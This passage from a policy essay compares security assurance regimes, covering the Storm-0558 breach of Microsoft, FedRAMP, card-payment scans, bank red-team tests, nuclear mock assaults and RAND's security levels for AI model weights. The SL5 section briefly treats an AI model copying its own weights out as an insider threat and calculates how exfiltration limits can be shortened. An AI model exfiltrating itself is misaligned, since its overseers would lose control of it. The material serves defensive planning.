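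Intruders did break into the engineer's account. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised the engineer's device at Affirmed Networks, a networking company, when Microsoft bought the company in 2020. Microsoft then gave the engineer corporate credentials and allowed the device onto its network. Between April and August 2021 the intruders used this access to look for information about identity systems.

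But Microsoft never found a crash file containing the key. It told the Cyber Safety Review Board in November 2023 that its published account was inaccurate, but didn't correct the account until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Its leading hypothesis was still that operational errors had let the key leave the secure system and that the intruders had reached it through the engineer's account. That is plausible, but Microsoft had no logs to confirm it. The board also noted that the intruders might have taken other keys or sensitive data.

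The delay mattered to customers because a company that doesn't know how an attacker got in can't be sure it has blocked that route.

### The alert called Big Yellow Taxi

On 15 June 2023 the State Department's security staff noticed unusual access to the department's mail systems. The next day they received several alerts from Big Yellow Taxi, a rule their own analysts had written.

The rule used a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records access to messages in a mailbox. The analysts had worked out which applications normally opened the department's mailboxes and how they behaved, and the rule raised an alarm when activity differed from that pattern. It had given false alarms before, and this activity could have been innocent too, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft on 16 June. Microsoft at first suspected stolen credentials or infected devices, and didn't discover until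 26 June that someone was forging tokens with Microsoft's own key.

State could write the rule only because it had bought Microsoft's more expensive G5 licences, which included the log. Few if any of the other victims had bought them. The intruders got into the Commerce Department's email by 6 June, and Commerce learned of this from Microsoft on 23 June. Microsoft then switched on the extra logging, but it had not collected those records for the earlier period.

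This is good evidence for threat-informed defence by a customer. State's analysts built the rule from three years of experience with unusual access to mailboxes. They did not need to know about the stolen key or the validation flaw. CISA later imitated the theft and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving records in this log. State initially told the FBI that the access to its mailboxes had begun on 13 June. If so, its staff noticed within days, whereas OPM had taken nearly a year.

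The rule did not prevent the theft of the 60,000 emails, and no customer could revoke the key or repair Microsoft's code. The log is also enormous, and the board heard that few organisations analysed it in detail, so a small agency could have paid for the same licence without noticing the theft.

The case for giving every customer the log is stronger than the case for expecting every customer to copy State, because one customer's alarm can protect all the others. Suppose that a victim with the log and a reasonable rule has a 10% chance of noticing such an intrusion within a month. If only one of the 22 organisations is equipped this way, the chance that anyone notices is 10%. If all 22 are, and their chances are independent, it is

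1 − 0.9²² ≈ 90%

The true figure would be lower, because customers with similar rules would tend to miss the same things. The board recommended that cloud companies provide such logs at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months. Microsoft had recently stopped charging extra for this kind of logging.

### What the board blamed

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It described a series of avoidable errors. Microsoft first stopped replacing keys, and built neither an automatic system to replace them nor an alert for old ones. The company also failed to notice that consumer keys worked on government accounts, failed to detect the forged tokens itself, and let a compromised device onto its network. The board judged Microsoft's security culture inadequate and in need of an overhaul.

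The Cyber Safety Review Board's most persuasive argument was a comparison of Microsoft with other cloud companies. After it was hacked in 2009, Google redesigned its identity system so that, as far as possible, it records every token it issues and can reject one it has no record of. Amazon's system signs each request so that the signature authorises only that action. Oracle gives each customer a separate pair of keys, so one stolen key can't open every customer's data. The same adversary had been after authentication secrets for over a decade, and Microsoft's competitors had designed their systems with that threat in mind.

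The comparison rests largely on what those competitors told the board in interviews. It shows that better designs were feasible, but not that Storm-0558 had tried and failed to break into the other companies' systems.

Microsoft cooperated fully with the review. In the weeks after the discovery it revoked the key, corrected the code that checked tokens, replaced other signing keys using safer infrastructure, and improved its monitoring. In November 2023 it announced a wider programme, the Secure Future Initiative. Rob Joyce, the former NSA hacking chief, served on the board and wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that he had seen Microsoft make a significant effort to clear out old technology and improve basic security. ProPublica quotes a company spokesperson as saying that redesign and stronger isolation had been a company-wide priority since 2023.

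The board was not satisfied. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that a different group, from Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, had accessed sensitive corporate email, and Microsoft later found that the group had also accessed source code. The board wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a reform plan with dates, and suggested that the company consider delaying new features until security had substantially improved. The board also wanted CISA to check every year which of the recommended practices each major provider followed, and to publish the results.

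This was the board's last completed review. In January 2025, the Trump administration dismissed its members and ended the board's unfinished inquiry into Salt Typhoon. The Department of Homeland Security described the dismissals as a way of cutting costs. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the board was still empty in November 2026.

The old board could not compel anyone to give evidence, and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, complained that nothing guarded against members' conflicts of interest. Two bills introduced in late 2026 would create a successor, one of them with subpoena power, but both will lapse unless Congress passes them by 3 January 2027. Without the old board, outsiders would know much less about the 2023 intrusion, including how long Microsoft had known that its published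 explanation was wrong.

### Would a stricter audit have caught it?

The board found that federal compliance rules did not consistently require sound practices for managing keys or issuing tokens. An assessor could therefore have met every FedRAMP requirement without checking the age of the consumer keys.

| Fault | What would probably have exposed it |
|---|---|
| A seven-year-old key was still valid | An inventory of active signing keys with their dates |
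| Consumer keys opened government mailboxes | A test using a token signed with the wrong kind of key |
| Microsoft could not recognise tokens it had not issued | A review of the design by someone thinking about stolen keys |
| An acquired company's device was already compromised | A search for intruders before connecting it |
| The key left the secure system unnoticed | Possibly nothing, though better logs might have shown when |

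A stricter audit would almost certainly have found the old key if it had covered the consumer system, since checking a key's date takes little skill. The key would have been useless in 2023 if Microsoft had retired it on schedule. But that might only have delayed the intruders, since nobody knows whether they could have gone back and stolen a newer one. Replacing keys monthly would at least have forced them to keep returning for new ones.

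An audit of documents would probably have missed the validation flaw, because Microsoft did not know about it and could not have documented it. A tester who asked what a stolen consumer key could open might have found the flaw quickly. Without it, the intruders could still have read personal accounts but not the government's mailboxes.

Stricter rules also need an auditor who can refuse certification, and FedRAMP's review of GCC High, Microsoft's more secure government service, suggests it was doubtful that FedRAMP could. From 2020, FedRAMP's reviewers asked for diagrams showing where data was encrypted as it moved between servers, starting with Exchange Online. ProPublica reports that after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, the reviewers still did not have the diagrams. FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023, a few months after the White House asked it about the email theft.

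A new director restarted the review in 2024. The second team also lacked confidence in the system's security, but FedRAMP authorised GCC High on 26 December that year, largely because agencies, which had been allowed to use it during the review, already depended on it. The authorisation came with a report warning of unknown risks.

Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation, and its representative complained that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams. The complaint may be fair, although reviewers told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely supplied such detail. According to a former reviewer, two outside firms that Microsoft had paid to assess GCC High privately told FedRAMP that they could not get the information they needed. One of them, Kratos, denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP,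 sees no inherent conflict of interest in the payments as long as auditors behave professionally. But being paid by the client gives even an honest assessor a reason not to press too hard.

### FedRAMP 20x

In March 2025 GSA announced FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the written description of a service's controls with Key Security Indicators. These are security outcomes that the provider must demonstrate, as far as possible through automated checks. The vendor Knox Systems (2026) counts 56 indicators at the low level and 61 at the moderate level. The provider builds the checks, and an outside assessor examines whether its approach is sound. Under FedRAMP's rules of June 2026, an application must show the state of the service as the provider verified it within the previous seven days, whereas the State Department's binders described a network for three years at a time.

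According to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*, the first pilot, in 2025, drew 26 complete submissions, and staff finished reviewing 13 of them. A second pilot, at the moderate level, drew 14 qualifying submissions, and FedRAMP granted that pilot's first authorizations in March 2026. FedRAMP has since renamed authorizations "certifications" and replaced the three impact levels with four classes. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) describes the program's status at the start of November.

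| Class | Nearest old level | Certifications under 20x |
|---|---|---|
| A | None (new entry level) | 7 |
| B | Low | 12, all from the pilot |
| C | Moderate | 1 full, about 14 from the pilot |
| D | High | None |

The AI search company Perplexity received the full Class C certification. OpenAI's ChatGPT has a certification from the pilot, and companies including Anthropic have started the process for nearly 100 products. In October FedRAMP asked for comments on requirements for a Class D pilot. Microsoft's GCC still holds its certification under the older process.

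Critics doubt that FedRAMP can examine what it certifies. ProPublica found that the programme had about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, the lowest in a decade, while it was approving services at a record rate. People who had worked there called the programme little more than a rubber stamp. GSA replied that oversight was stronger than before, and that the programme's job was to give agencies enough information to judge the risk, not to decide whether a service was secure enough. FedRAMP (2025) had described the move to this role as an alternative to trying to eliminate all risk.

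GSA is right that an agency knows best how much a breach would harm it. But many agencies don't have the staff to review a cloud company's evidence, and the government created FedRAMP partly so that each agency wouldn't have to. Eric Mill, a former GSA official who helped write the White House's 2024 policy for the programme, said that after a breach the public would not expect FedRAMP to call itself "just a paper-pusher".

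Automated indicators are an improvement for anything a program can count. If FedRAMP had required a daily check of every active signing key and applied it to the consumer system, the check would have flagged the 2016 key years before anyone used it against the State Department. But it would have missed the flawed code that accepted consumer keys for government mailboxes, which someone could find only by trying to break in with such a key.

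## Audits and staged attacks at card merchants, banks and nuclear plants

Microsoft chose and paid the firms that assessed its cloud for the US government. Online shops that take payment cards get their certificates in much the same way. Financial regulators in Britain and the EU go further by making large banks undergo staged attacks on their live systems, and US nuclear plants have to fight off mock assaults.

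### A shop with 35 flaws

Visa, MasterCard and other card brands set up the PCI Security Standards Council, which writes the security rules for every company that handles card data. An online shop has to show its bank that it complies. Every quarter it fills in a questionnaire and undergoes a remote scan by an outside company. Only shops with more than six million card transactions a year must always have an on-site audit, so most need just the questionnaire and the scan. The fullest questionnaire has 340 questions, and a scanner can check the answers to 31 of them.

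Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested the scans by building an online shop with 35 deliberate flaws. A remote scanner could in principle detect 29 of them, and the council's rules required a merchant to fix 26 of those before getting a certificate. The researchers ordered scans from six companies as ordinary customers. They fixed only what each company required and ordered another scan, to find the least work that would earn a certificate.

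| Scanner | Approved by the council | Price | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when it certified the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| 1 and 4 (same scanning system) | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

Even the strictest scanner certified the shop while it still had seven flaws that the rules required a merchant to fix. Two of these flaws let an attacker send commands to the database through a login form. None of the six scanners detected that the shop's login pages sent passwords unencrypted.

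Some of these misses are excusable, because flaws inside a web application are hard to find from outside. Four general-purpose website scanners did little better on the flaws that the card scanners had missed. But all six card scanners found that the shop's database was open to the internet, and only two made the shop close it. Rahaman and colleagues suggest that scanners are lenient because a strict one may lose customers who are tired of failing. The firms that assess cloud services for FedRAMP have the same incentive.

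The researchers then checked 1,203 live sites that took card payments, using 17 tests that would not disrupt them. Of these sites, 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them from certification, and 43% had two or more. The most common flaw, on 63% of sites, was loading external scripts without checking whether they had been altered. An attacker can use that flaw only by first tampering with a script, so the 86% figure overstates how many sites were easy to rob. Still, 169 sites did not force visitors onto an encrypted connection, and 59 left a database port open to the internet.

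The researchers assumed that most of these sites had passed their scans, because banks require it. If some had not, the banks that didn't read the reports are at fault. The measurements date from 2019, and the council has since replaced that version of its standard.

Planting known flaws would be useful elsewhere because it tests the assessor as well as the system. The council does this before it approves a scanner, and keeps changing the test so that scanners can't learn the answers. FedRAMP could have a cloud provider leave an expired signing key in a test system, then see which assessors report it.

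Even an imperfect certification scheme helps protect merchants from card thieves, who can target thousands of other shops, but a large bank can't count on attackers going elsewhere.

### A staged attack on a bank

British regulators have used a scheme called CBEST since 2014 to test the banks, insurers and market operators that matter most to the financial system. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* explains that a test can be part of normal supervision, follow an incident, or come at the firm's own request. The average test takes 9 to 12 months.

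Suppose the regulators choose a bank that handles a large share of the country's payments. They write to the bank and name the services they want tested, such as payments between companies. The bank forms a small control group of senior staff, the only employees allowed to know about the test. This group identifies the computer systems the payments depend on and agrees with the regulators what the attackers should try to do, such as altering a payment or stopping all of them.

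The bank then hires two kinds of specialist, both accredited by the Bank of England. An intelligence provider spends about ten weeks studying the bank as an attacker would, looking for exposed servers, leaked documents and staff who reveal too much about their work online. It also identifies which real groups might attack the bank and how they operate. Real attackers may have months to prepare, so the bank describes its systems to the provider to save time.

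The provider turns this material into scenarios. One could describe a state-backed group that enters through a software supplier, steals an administrator's password and moves towards the payment system. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* requires the specialists to always consider attacks by insiders and through suppliers, two of the methods that distinguish states from most criminals. The regulators comment on the scenarios at a workshop before the attack begins.

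Penetration testers then carry out the scenarios, in a phase that lasts about 14 weeks including planning. They attack the live systems that customers depend on, unless there is a legal or ethical reason not to, and the bank's security staff don't know it is a test. The testers usually report to the control group and the regulators every week, and the control group can halt the test if it threatens to disrupt a service. If the testers get stuck, the control group can give them a "leg up", such as a working account, so they can test the defences further in. The testers note this help in their report.

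Afterwards the testers interview the bank's security staff and assess how well the staff detected and responded to the attack. The testers also give an opinion on what they could have achieved with more time and money. The bank writes a remediation plan, the regulators comment on it, and supervisors monitor the fixes for six months to a year, or longer if necessary.

The bank pays for this work, as a shop pays for its scan, but it has less opportunity to seek a lenient result. The regulators choose the services, attend the main meetings and can demand drafts of the reports. The specialists must tell the regulators if they suspect the bank of warning its security staff or leaving a weak system out of the test. Regulators also urge banks to change testers from one test to the next.

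### Why nobody fails

The control group sees the full results, and the testers write a summary for the board. The regulators receive the findings without staff names, server addresses or similar details that would be valuable to a thief. Other firms see only an anonymised report on common weaknesses.

CBEST has no pass mark. A pass or fail result would mean little, because testers who are given an account at the start may reach the payment system of even a well-run bank, and a few weeks of failed attacks prove little about a stronger attacker. A pass mark would also give the bank a reason to keep its weakest systems out of the test. Without one, however, customers and investors can't tell whether a bank fixed its faults or disputed them, so it is up to the supervisor to make sure the faults are fixed.

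The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic*, published in January 2026, covers 13 assessments in which testers used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. The testers imitated attackers that included state groups, organised criminals and malicious insiders. Many of these tactics exploited ordinary weaknesses, such as unpatched systems, weak passwords, and credentials that staff had left in spreadsheets and shared folders. Some help desks barely checked who was asking for help. Poor separation between parts of a network let testers reach sensitive systems, and badly tuned alarms failed to detect them early on.

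American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* points out that banks already subscribe to databases of known flaws. The banks also scored themselves above target in every area of threat intelligence. They evidently knew a good deal about their adversaries, but they still hadn't deleted the spreadsheets.

These results fit Rob Joyce's remark that state hackers seldom need secret flaws, but they don't confirm it, because testers with a few weeks and a limited budget will use easy methods where those work. The thematic report doesn't say how many firms had each weakness, how often testers reached their targets or how often defenders caught them, so after more than a decade of tests, outsiders can't tell whether British banks have become harder to break into.

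The tests leave out some of what a state might do. Physical attacks and attacks that flood a network with traffic may be out of scope, and testers stop once they have enough access to destroy data. Regulators suggest that firms examine such scenarios separately.

### The European version

In 2018 the European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks published TIBER-EU, a common framework for tests that follow much the same steps as CBEST. Each country could decide whether to adopt it.

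The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, made such tests mandatory for financial firms that the authorities select. These firms must normally undergo a threat-led test of live systems at least every three years. Detailed rules under the act require at least 12 weeks of active attack, after which testers and defenders go through the attack together. The central banks revised TIBER-EU in 2025 to match DORA's requirements.

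DORA lets some firms use their own staff as testers, provided that outsiders carry out every third test. The largest banks must always use outside testers, and all firms must get their threat intelligence from outside. Outsiders cost more, but employees who attack their own bank may overlook the same weaknesses as their colleagues and hesitate to embarrass them.

At the end, the authority issues an attestation that the test followed the rules, so that regulators in other EU countries can accept the test without requiring another. The attestation covers how the test was done, not whether the bank kept the attackers out. A bank with dozens of serious findings can receive one, so a customer would be wrong to read it as a security certificate.

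Three years is also a long time in a large network, where software changes every week, as the State Department found. In the meantime, someone has to check patches, accounts and settings, and most of that work is compliance.

### Mock assaults on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets a design basis threat, which describes the attackers that a nuclear plant must be able to defeat, including their characteristics, equipment and tactics. The NRC keeps the details secret. For power reactors, the threat is sabotage that could release radiation. Two fuel facilities that handle highly enriched uranium must also be able to prevent its theft. The nuclear rules are among the seven regimes that Mitch and colleagues compared.

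Since 2005 the law has required the NRC to test each plant at least once every three years with a force-on-force exercise, a mock assault on the plant's guards. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how the exercises worked in 2025. Inspectors first walked the site, studied where the guards would stand, and played out attacks on a model of the plant. They then took advice from serving members of the US Special Operations Command and wrote scenarios aimed at the weaknesses they had seen.

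A mock adversary force carried out the scenarios, using electronic equipment to simulate gunfire and explosions. The attackers tried to reach and "destroy" a target set, the smallest combination of equipment whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or expose spent fuel. One team of guards tried to stop them while another stayed out of the exercise and kept guarding the plant.

The NRC tested 17 power plants and one fuel facility in 2025.

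| Result | Exercises | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 30 | The guards carried out the protective plan successfully |
| Marginal | 1 | The guards saved the target set as a whole, but the attackers "destroyed" part of it |
| Ineffective | 2 | The guards did not carry out the plan effectively |
| Cancelled | 3 | Bad weather stopped two, and a lapse in government funding one |

The two ineffective exercises were 6% of the 33 that took place. If they took place at different sites, 11% of the sites had an ineffective exercise. The NRC has recorded zero to two ineffective exercises a year since 2018. Plants did far worse in the 1990s. Edwin Lyman, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists and has long criticised the NRC, writes in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026) that 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 could not stop the mock attackers from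 causing a simulated meltdown. He agrees that security has improved a great deal since then.

The consequences of an ineffective exercise are mild. The plant has to correct the fault, but the NRC has rated every such exercise since 2018 as having "very low security significance", its lowest rating. That rating is too low for a guard force that can't carry out its plan against the enemy it is supposed to defeat.

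The staged assaults on nuclear plants test guards rather than computers. The NRC checks plants' digital security mainly through inspections. In 2025, these inspections produced 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants. The NRC expects fewer such findings as plants gain experience, and its staff have proposed inspecting every three years instead of every two.

### Announced and artificial

Plant staff know well in advance that a mock assault is coming, because inspectors spend the first phase of the exercise at the plant and the owner has to provide an extra team of guards. The plants that did badly in the 1990s had strengthened their security before the tests. Failure in an announced exercise can show that a plan is bad, but success shows only what the guards can do when they are rested, ready and expecting an attack.

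Banks can keep their tests secret from the defenders because the tests carry little risk of physical harm. A surprise staged assault on a nuclear plant would be extremely dangerous because the guards carry loaded weapons. A regulator could test the guards' alertness separately, for example by checking, unannounced, how quickly they answer an alarm.

The exercises also differ from a real attack in ways that can affect who wins. NRC staff wrote in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) that simulations and time-outs can skew a plant's performance. Some tactics, such as entering through narrow openings that cross the security boundary, are especially hard to simulate fairly. The staff planned to stop staging these tactics and to assess them through other inspections. They also planned to evaluate an industry-developed scoring system that would cap how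 many of the enemy's listed abilities one scenario could include.

A cap could make scenarios more realistic, since few attackers would use every weapon and trick at once. It also means a plant might never be tested against the full threat it is legally required to defeat. The staff acknowledged that people might see it that way.

The staff also proposed dropping the words "effective" and "ineffective", which they blamed for a "win or lose" mindset and for disputes over scenarios. An ineffective exercise would no longer count as a violation by itself, and plants could write their own scenarios for the NRC to approve. In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), a memorandum of 2 April, the commissioners approved the staff's revisions. According to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), they also decided to phase out NRC-led exercises by 2028.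 Plants will then run one exercise per cycle while the NRC observes.

The staff had argued for keeping two exercises per inspection, because one may end quickly or test only a narrow line of attack. Suppose a plant's defences would fail against 30% of plausible scenarios. One exercise has a 30% chance of revealing the problem, while two, if their scenarios are unrelated, have a chance of

1 − 0.7² = 51%

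After one successful exercise, the NRC would normally wait three years before evaluating another, though the plant might find a fault that the exercise missed in its own annual exercises.

The NRC (2026) defends the new arrangement on the grounds that it keeps the power to review and approve scenarios, and that owners can use their resources better. Lyman thinks that replacing NRC-run exercises is legally dubious. The industry proposed much the same thing after bad test results in the 1990s. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the tests, called that proposal "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford".

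Dropping the labels is defensible because CBEST doesn't use them either, but CBEST has safeguards that compensate. Outside testers attack the bank without the defenders' knowledge, and regulators choose what to test. A nuclear plant that runs its own announced exercise will have few of these safeguards. The change also removes the count of ineffective exercises from the NRC's reports to Congress, although British regulators publish even less about banks.

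The NRC is also revising the underlying requirements. A rule that the NRC (2026) proposed in June would, among other changes, reduce random drug testing of workers at most plants. Lyman objects more to the rule's new definition of sabotage. He says that attackers could cause a meltdown as severe as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979, and it would not count as radiological sabotage if the expected radiation doses to the public stayed within set limits.

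### An enemy of the United States

A 1967 federal rule, 10 CFR 50.13, exempts companies applying for a nuclear reactor licence from having to protect against attacks or sabotage by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or another person. The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed reactors at the time, adopted the rule during a dispute over the Turkey Point plant in Florida, in which an opponent argued that the plant should be able to withstand an attack from Cuba.

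The commission answered that the armed forces and security agencies defend the country, and that nobody could practicably build a reactor to survive the full range of modern weapons. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968).

The rule depends on who the attackers are, unlike the design basis threat, which depends on their capabilities. Guards can't tell who sent the intruders, so a small team of foreign commandos would meet the same defences as a group of terrorists. In practice the rule mostly excuses owners from preparing for weapons that only a state is likely to use, such as missiles. The NRC has never required defences against attack by jets or drones either, as Lyman notes, although the jet attacks of 11 September 2001 did not come from a state.

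This division of labour makes sense for an armed attack. The government would notice a missile strike on a reactor at once and could retaliate, and the prospect of retaliation deters most states. It makes less sense for spying, because the government can't respond to a theft that nobody has noticed, and OPM took 343 days to find its second intruder. If the law left defence against foreign intelligence services entirely to the government, a company's network would be unprotected from them unless government agencies were already helping to watch it.

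Leaving the whole job to the company is also unrealistic, because a company can't recruit informants inside a foreign intelligence service or threaten a foreign government with sanctions. Under CBEST, the British regulators' testing scheme, testers imitate state groups and the bank has to deal with the weaknesses they find, but it doesn't have to keep every such group out. That is reasonable for a bank that mainly fears an interruption to payments, because it can restart them. It is less reassuring for a company whose worst fear is that someone will copy a file, since the copying can't be undone.

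The design basis threat is a better model for such a company, because it sets out which attackers the company must defeat and provides a way to test whether it can. But a regulator can define those attackers by what a private company can reasonably be expected to defeat, instead of by who is likely to attack. The NRC's staff took account of what companies can defeat when they said that capped scenarios should be reasonable for a private security force to defend against. That is fair, since a test that every company fails would soon lose support. But if a likely attacker is stronger than the one in the test, passing is only weak evidence that the company could stop that attacker.

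The 1967 rule at least makes clear that stronger enemies of reactors are the government's responsibility. A government that set a similar limit for companies holding AI model weights would also have to decide which agency deals with attackers above that limit, and what the agency does before the weights are stolen.

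## RAND's security levels and the SL5 standard for AI developers

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) published a scale that describes five classes of attacker and the protections a company would probably need against each. The scale is the closest thing AI companies have to the nuclear industry's design basis threat, but RAND cannot require anyone to follow it. In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, published a first draft of a standard for the top level.

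### What makes weights hard to guard

A model's weights are the product of nearly everything its developer spent on chips, data and research. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids that cost and can use the model without anyone monitoring the requests. RAND estimated in 2024 that running the model would cost the thief less than half a cent per 750 words.

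An attacker needs only one copy of a model's weights. The developer can't recover that copy or disable it, whereas Microsoft could revoke its stolen signing key. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites leaks from Meta and Mistral.

A company can't keep its model weights in locked storage, because it uses them every time the model answers a question. RAND lists five settings in which the weights need protection: training, research, internal use, public access over the internet, and running copies on another organisation's machines.

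The size of a leading model's weights helps defenders, because copying terabytes of data takes time and creates a lot of network traffic. Companies can also give most users an interface that doesn't expose the weights, since those users need only the model's answers. A model's architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together, is much harder to protect because an engineer can remember it.

### Five classes of attacker and 38 ways in

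RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six government security specialists and 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. They helped RAND define the classes of attacker and compile a list of 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting unpatched software and using stolen passwords to bribery, wiretaps and military takeover. RAND included a method if there was evidence that someone had used it, if several experts vouched for secret cases, or if most of the experts who commented on it thought it would soon be practical.

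The experts then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method in a single operation against an ordinary technology company. RAND generally assigned each protection to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the method it blocks.

If the experts scored the reading of a computer's stray radio signals at 1 for the three weaker classes of attacker, 2 for the fourth and 4 for the fifth, shielding against it would first appear at SL4. RAND's SL4 list includes protection against the simplest attacks of this kind, and SL5 adds defences against more advanced ones. Eight of the 38 attack methods are realistic only for the two most capable classes, so a company that has planned only for criminals may never have considered them.

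Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Testing it adds | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and indiscriminate mass attacks | Internal reviews | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Outside reviews; a programme for finding and reporting flaws | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Continual penetration tests, including of buildings; an elite outside red team that sees designs and code | 2 |
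| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence services and state groups | Testers who have dealt with intelligence agencies; attempts to extract the weights | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A search for unknown flaws in crucial places | 8 |

The layers matter because RAND assumes that a state will have zero-days for some of them. If the layers are independent and an intruder has a 50% chance of getting past each one, the intruder will get past two layers 25% of the time and eight layers 0.4% of the time.

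RAND's lists also borrow from older compliance schemes. SL3 includes the Defense Department's basic requirements for contractors and, in future, its Level 3 certification. SL4 includes FedRAMP's high baseline, and SL5 includes protection equivalent to that of top-secret compartmented intelligence. But RAND says its levels are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and should inform a security team's judgement rather than replace it.

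### From "SL3 is enough" to "nothing would work"

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3, but they disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, including the most capable states, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

There is little public evidence to settle this. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the great majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The SolarWinds and Microsoft breaches did become public, and they count against the optimists because both companies were large targets with security staff. However, neither had anything like SL3 protection around what the intruders wanted. The pessimists may know things they can't say, but their view would make any spending beyond SL4 pointless,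 and RAND did not adopt it. RAND defines SL5 cautiously, as a system that one could "plausibly" claim would thwart most of the best-resourced state attacks.

The experts also disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights: some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. They agreed more about which measures belonged in each level than about which ones improved security most. A company that can afford only half of SL4's measures therefore has little guidance on which to choose, much as OPM's director could not tell from the auditors' summary which gap was the most dangerous.

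There was overwhelming agreement on the value of modern, well-run basic infrastructure and of confidential computing. In confidential computing, the chip keeps data encrypted except while processing it, so an intruder who controls the rest of the machine still can't read the weights. The technology was not yet ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

### Who wrote the SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, describes itself as a project within the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit. It brought together security engineers from AI companies, data-centre operators, chip makers and government specialists. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) thank the heads or deputy heads of security at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Rob Joyce, the former NSA hacking chief, but warn that this doesn't imply endorsement.

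The SL5 standard is meant to protect against an operation equivalent to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, who can spend years and up to $1 billion on it. The standard is mainly for a company whose AI is close to doing all of its AI research. Such a company would earn more from its best model's internal discoveries than from selling access to the model, so it could afford to disconnect the model from the internet.

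The draft is an overlay, a published set of changes and additions to a general catalogue of security controls, in this case NIST's SP 800-53. Thiergart and colleagues chose this form because high-security organisations already use the catalogue, and because an overlay shows only what is new. The draft covers 43 controls. For ten of these, the guidance is mostly to apply NIST's existing guide to supply-chain risk. A later version is supposed to add the ordinary controls, starting from the Defense Department's rules for secret data in the cloud.

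Work on the SL5 standard began with the security measures that take longest to put in place. A company can install a patch in a day, but it can't shield a finished building or add a security feature to a chip that is already in production. It also can't quickly find and vet enough people. The goal is to let companies switch to SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

### A pipe too narrow for the weights

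The biggest departure from current practice is that a company would develop, train and run its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights would stay in sealed sections of that network called weight enclaves, each in a single building. Only code the company has tested and signed could run there, and researchers could not write and try out code interactively, which is how many now work.

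Hardware at the edge of each enclave would limit how much data can leave per second. The idea relies on the difference in size between a model and its answers. Thiergart and colleagues leave the limit open, but suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes and the limit is 100 kilobits per second. The shortest time in which anyone could copy them out is

(2 × 10¹² bytes × 8) ÷ 10⁵ bits per second = 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 5 years

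| Outbound limit | Time to copy two terabytes | Ordinary text it could carry, at six bytes a word |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 208 million words a second |
| 10 megabits a second | 19 days | 208,000 words a second |
| 100 kilobits a second | 5 years | 2,080 words a second |

This control is unusually good because it works whether or not anyone notices the theft and no matter who is sending the data, even if it is the model itself. The draft treats a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but doesn't yet include measures specifically for that.

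The limit is weaker than the table suggests. A thief can store each number less precisely and still have a useful model. If that shrinks the file to a quarter of its size, the theft takes 15 months instead of five years. If the company also keeps a copy in each of five enclaves, a thief who takes a different fifth from each needs only three months. A research idea that fits on one page can leave in a fraction of a second. Larger authorised transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted disks, which makes the disks and their keys an obvious target.

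RAND's experts had already argued heatedly about such limits, which some thought extremely useful and easy to tolerate and others thought ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. The table suggests that both sides could be right about different companies, since two thousand words a second would be enough for a team of researchers but far too few for a public chatbot with millions of users. A company that sells access to its best model therefore needs another copy outside the sealed network, and SL5 does not protect that copy. RAND says that serving customers at SL5 needs more research and development.

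### Windowless rooms, new chips and vetted staff

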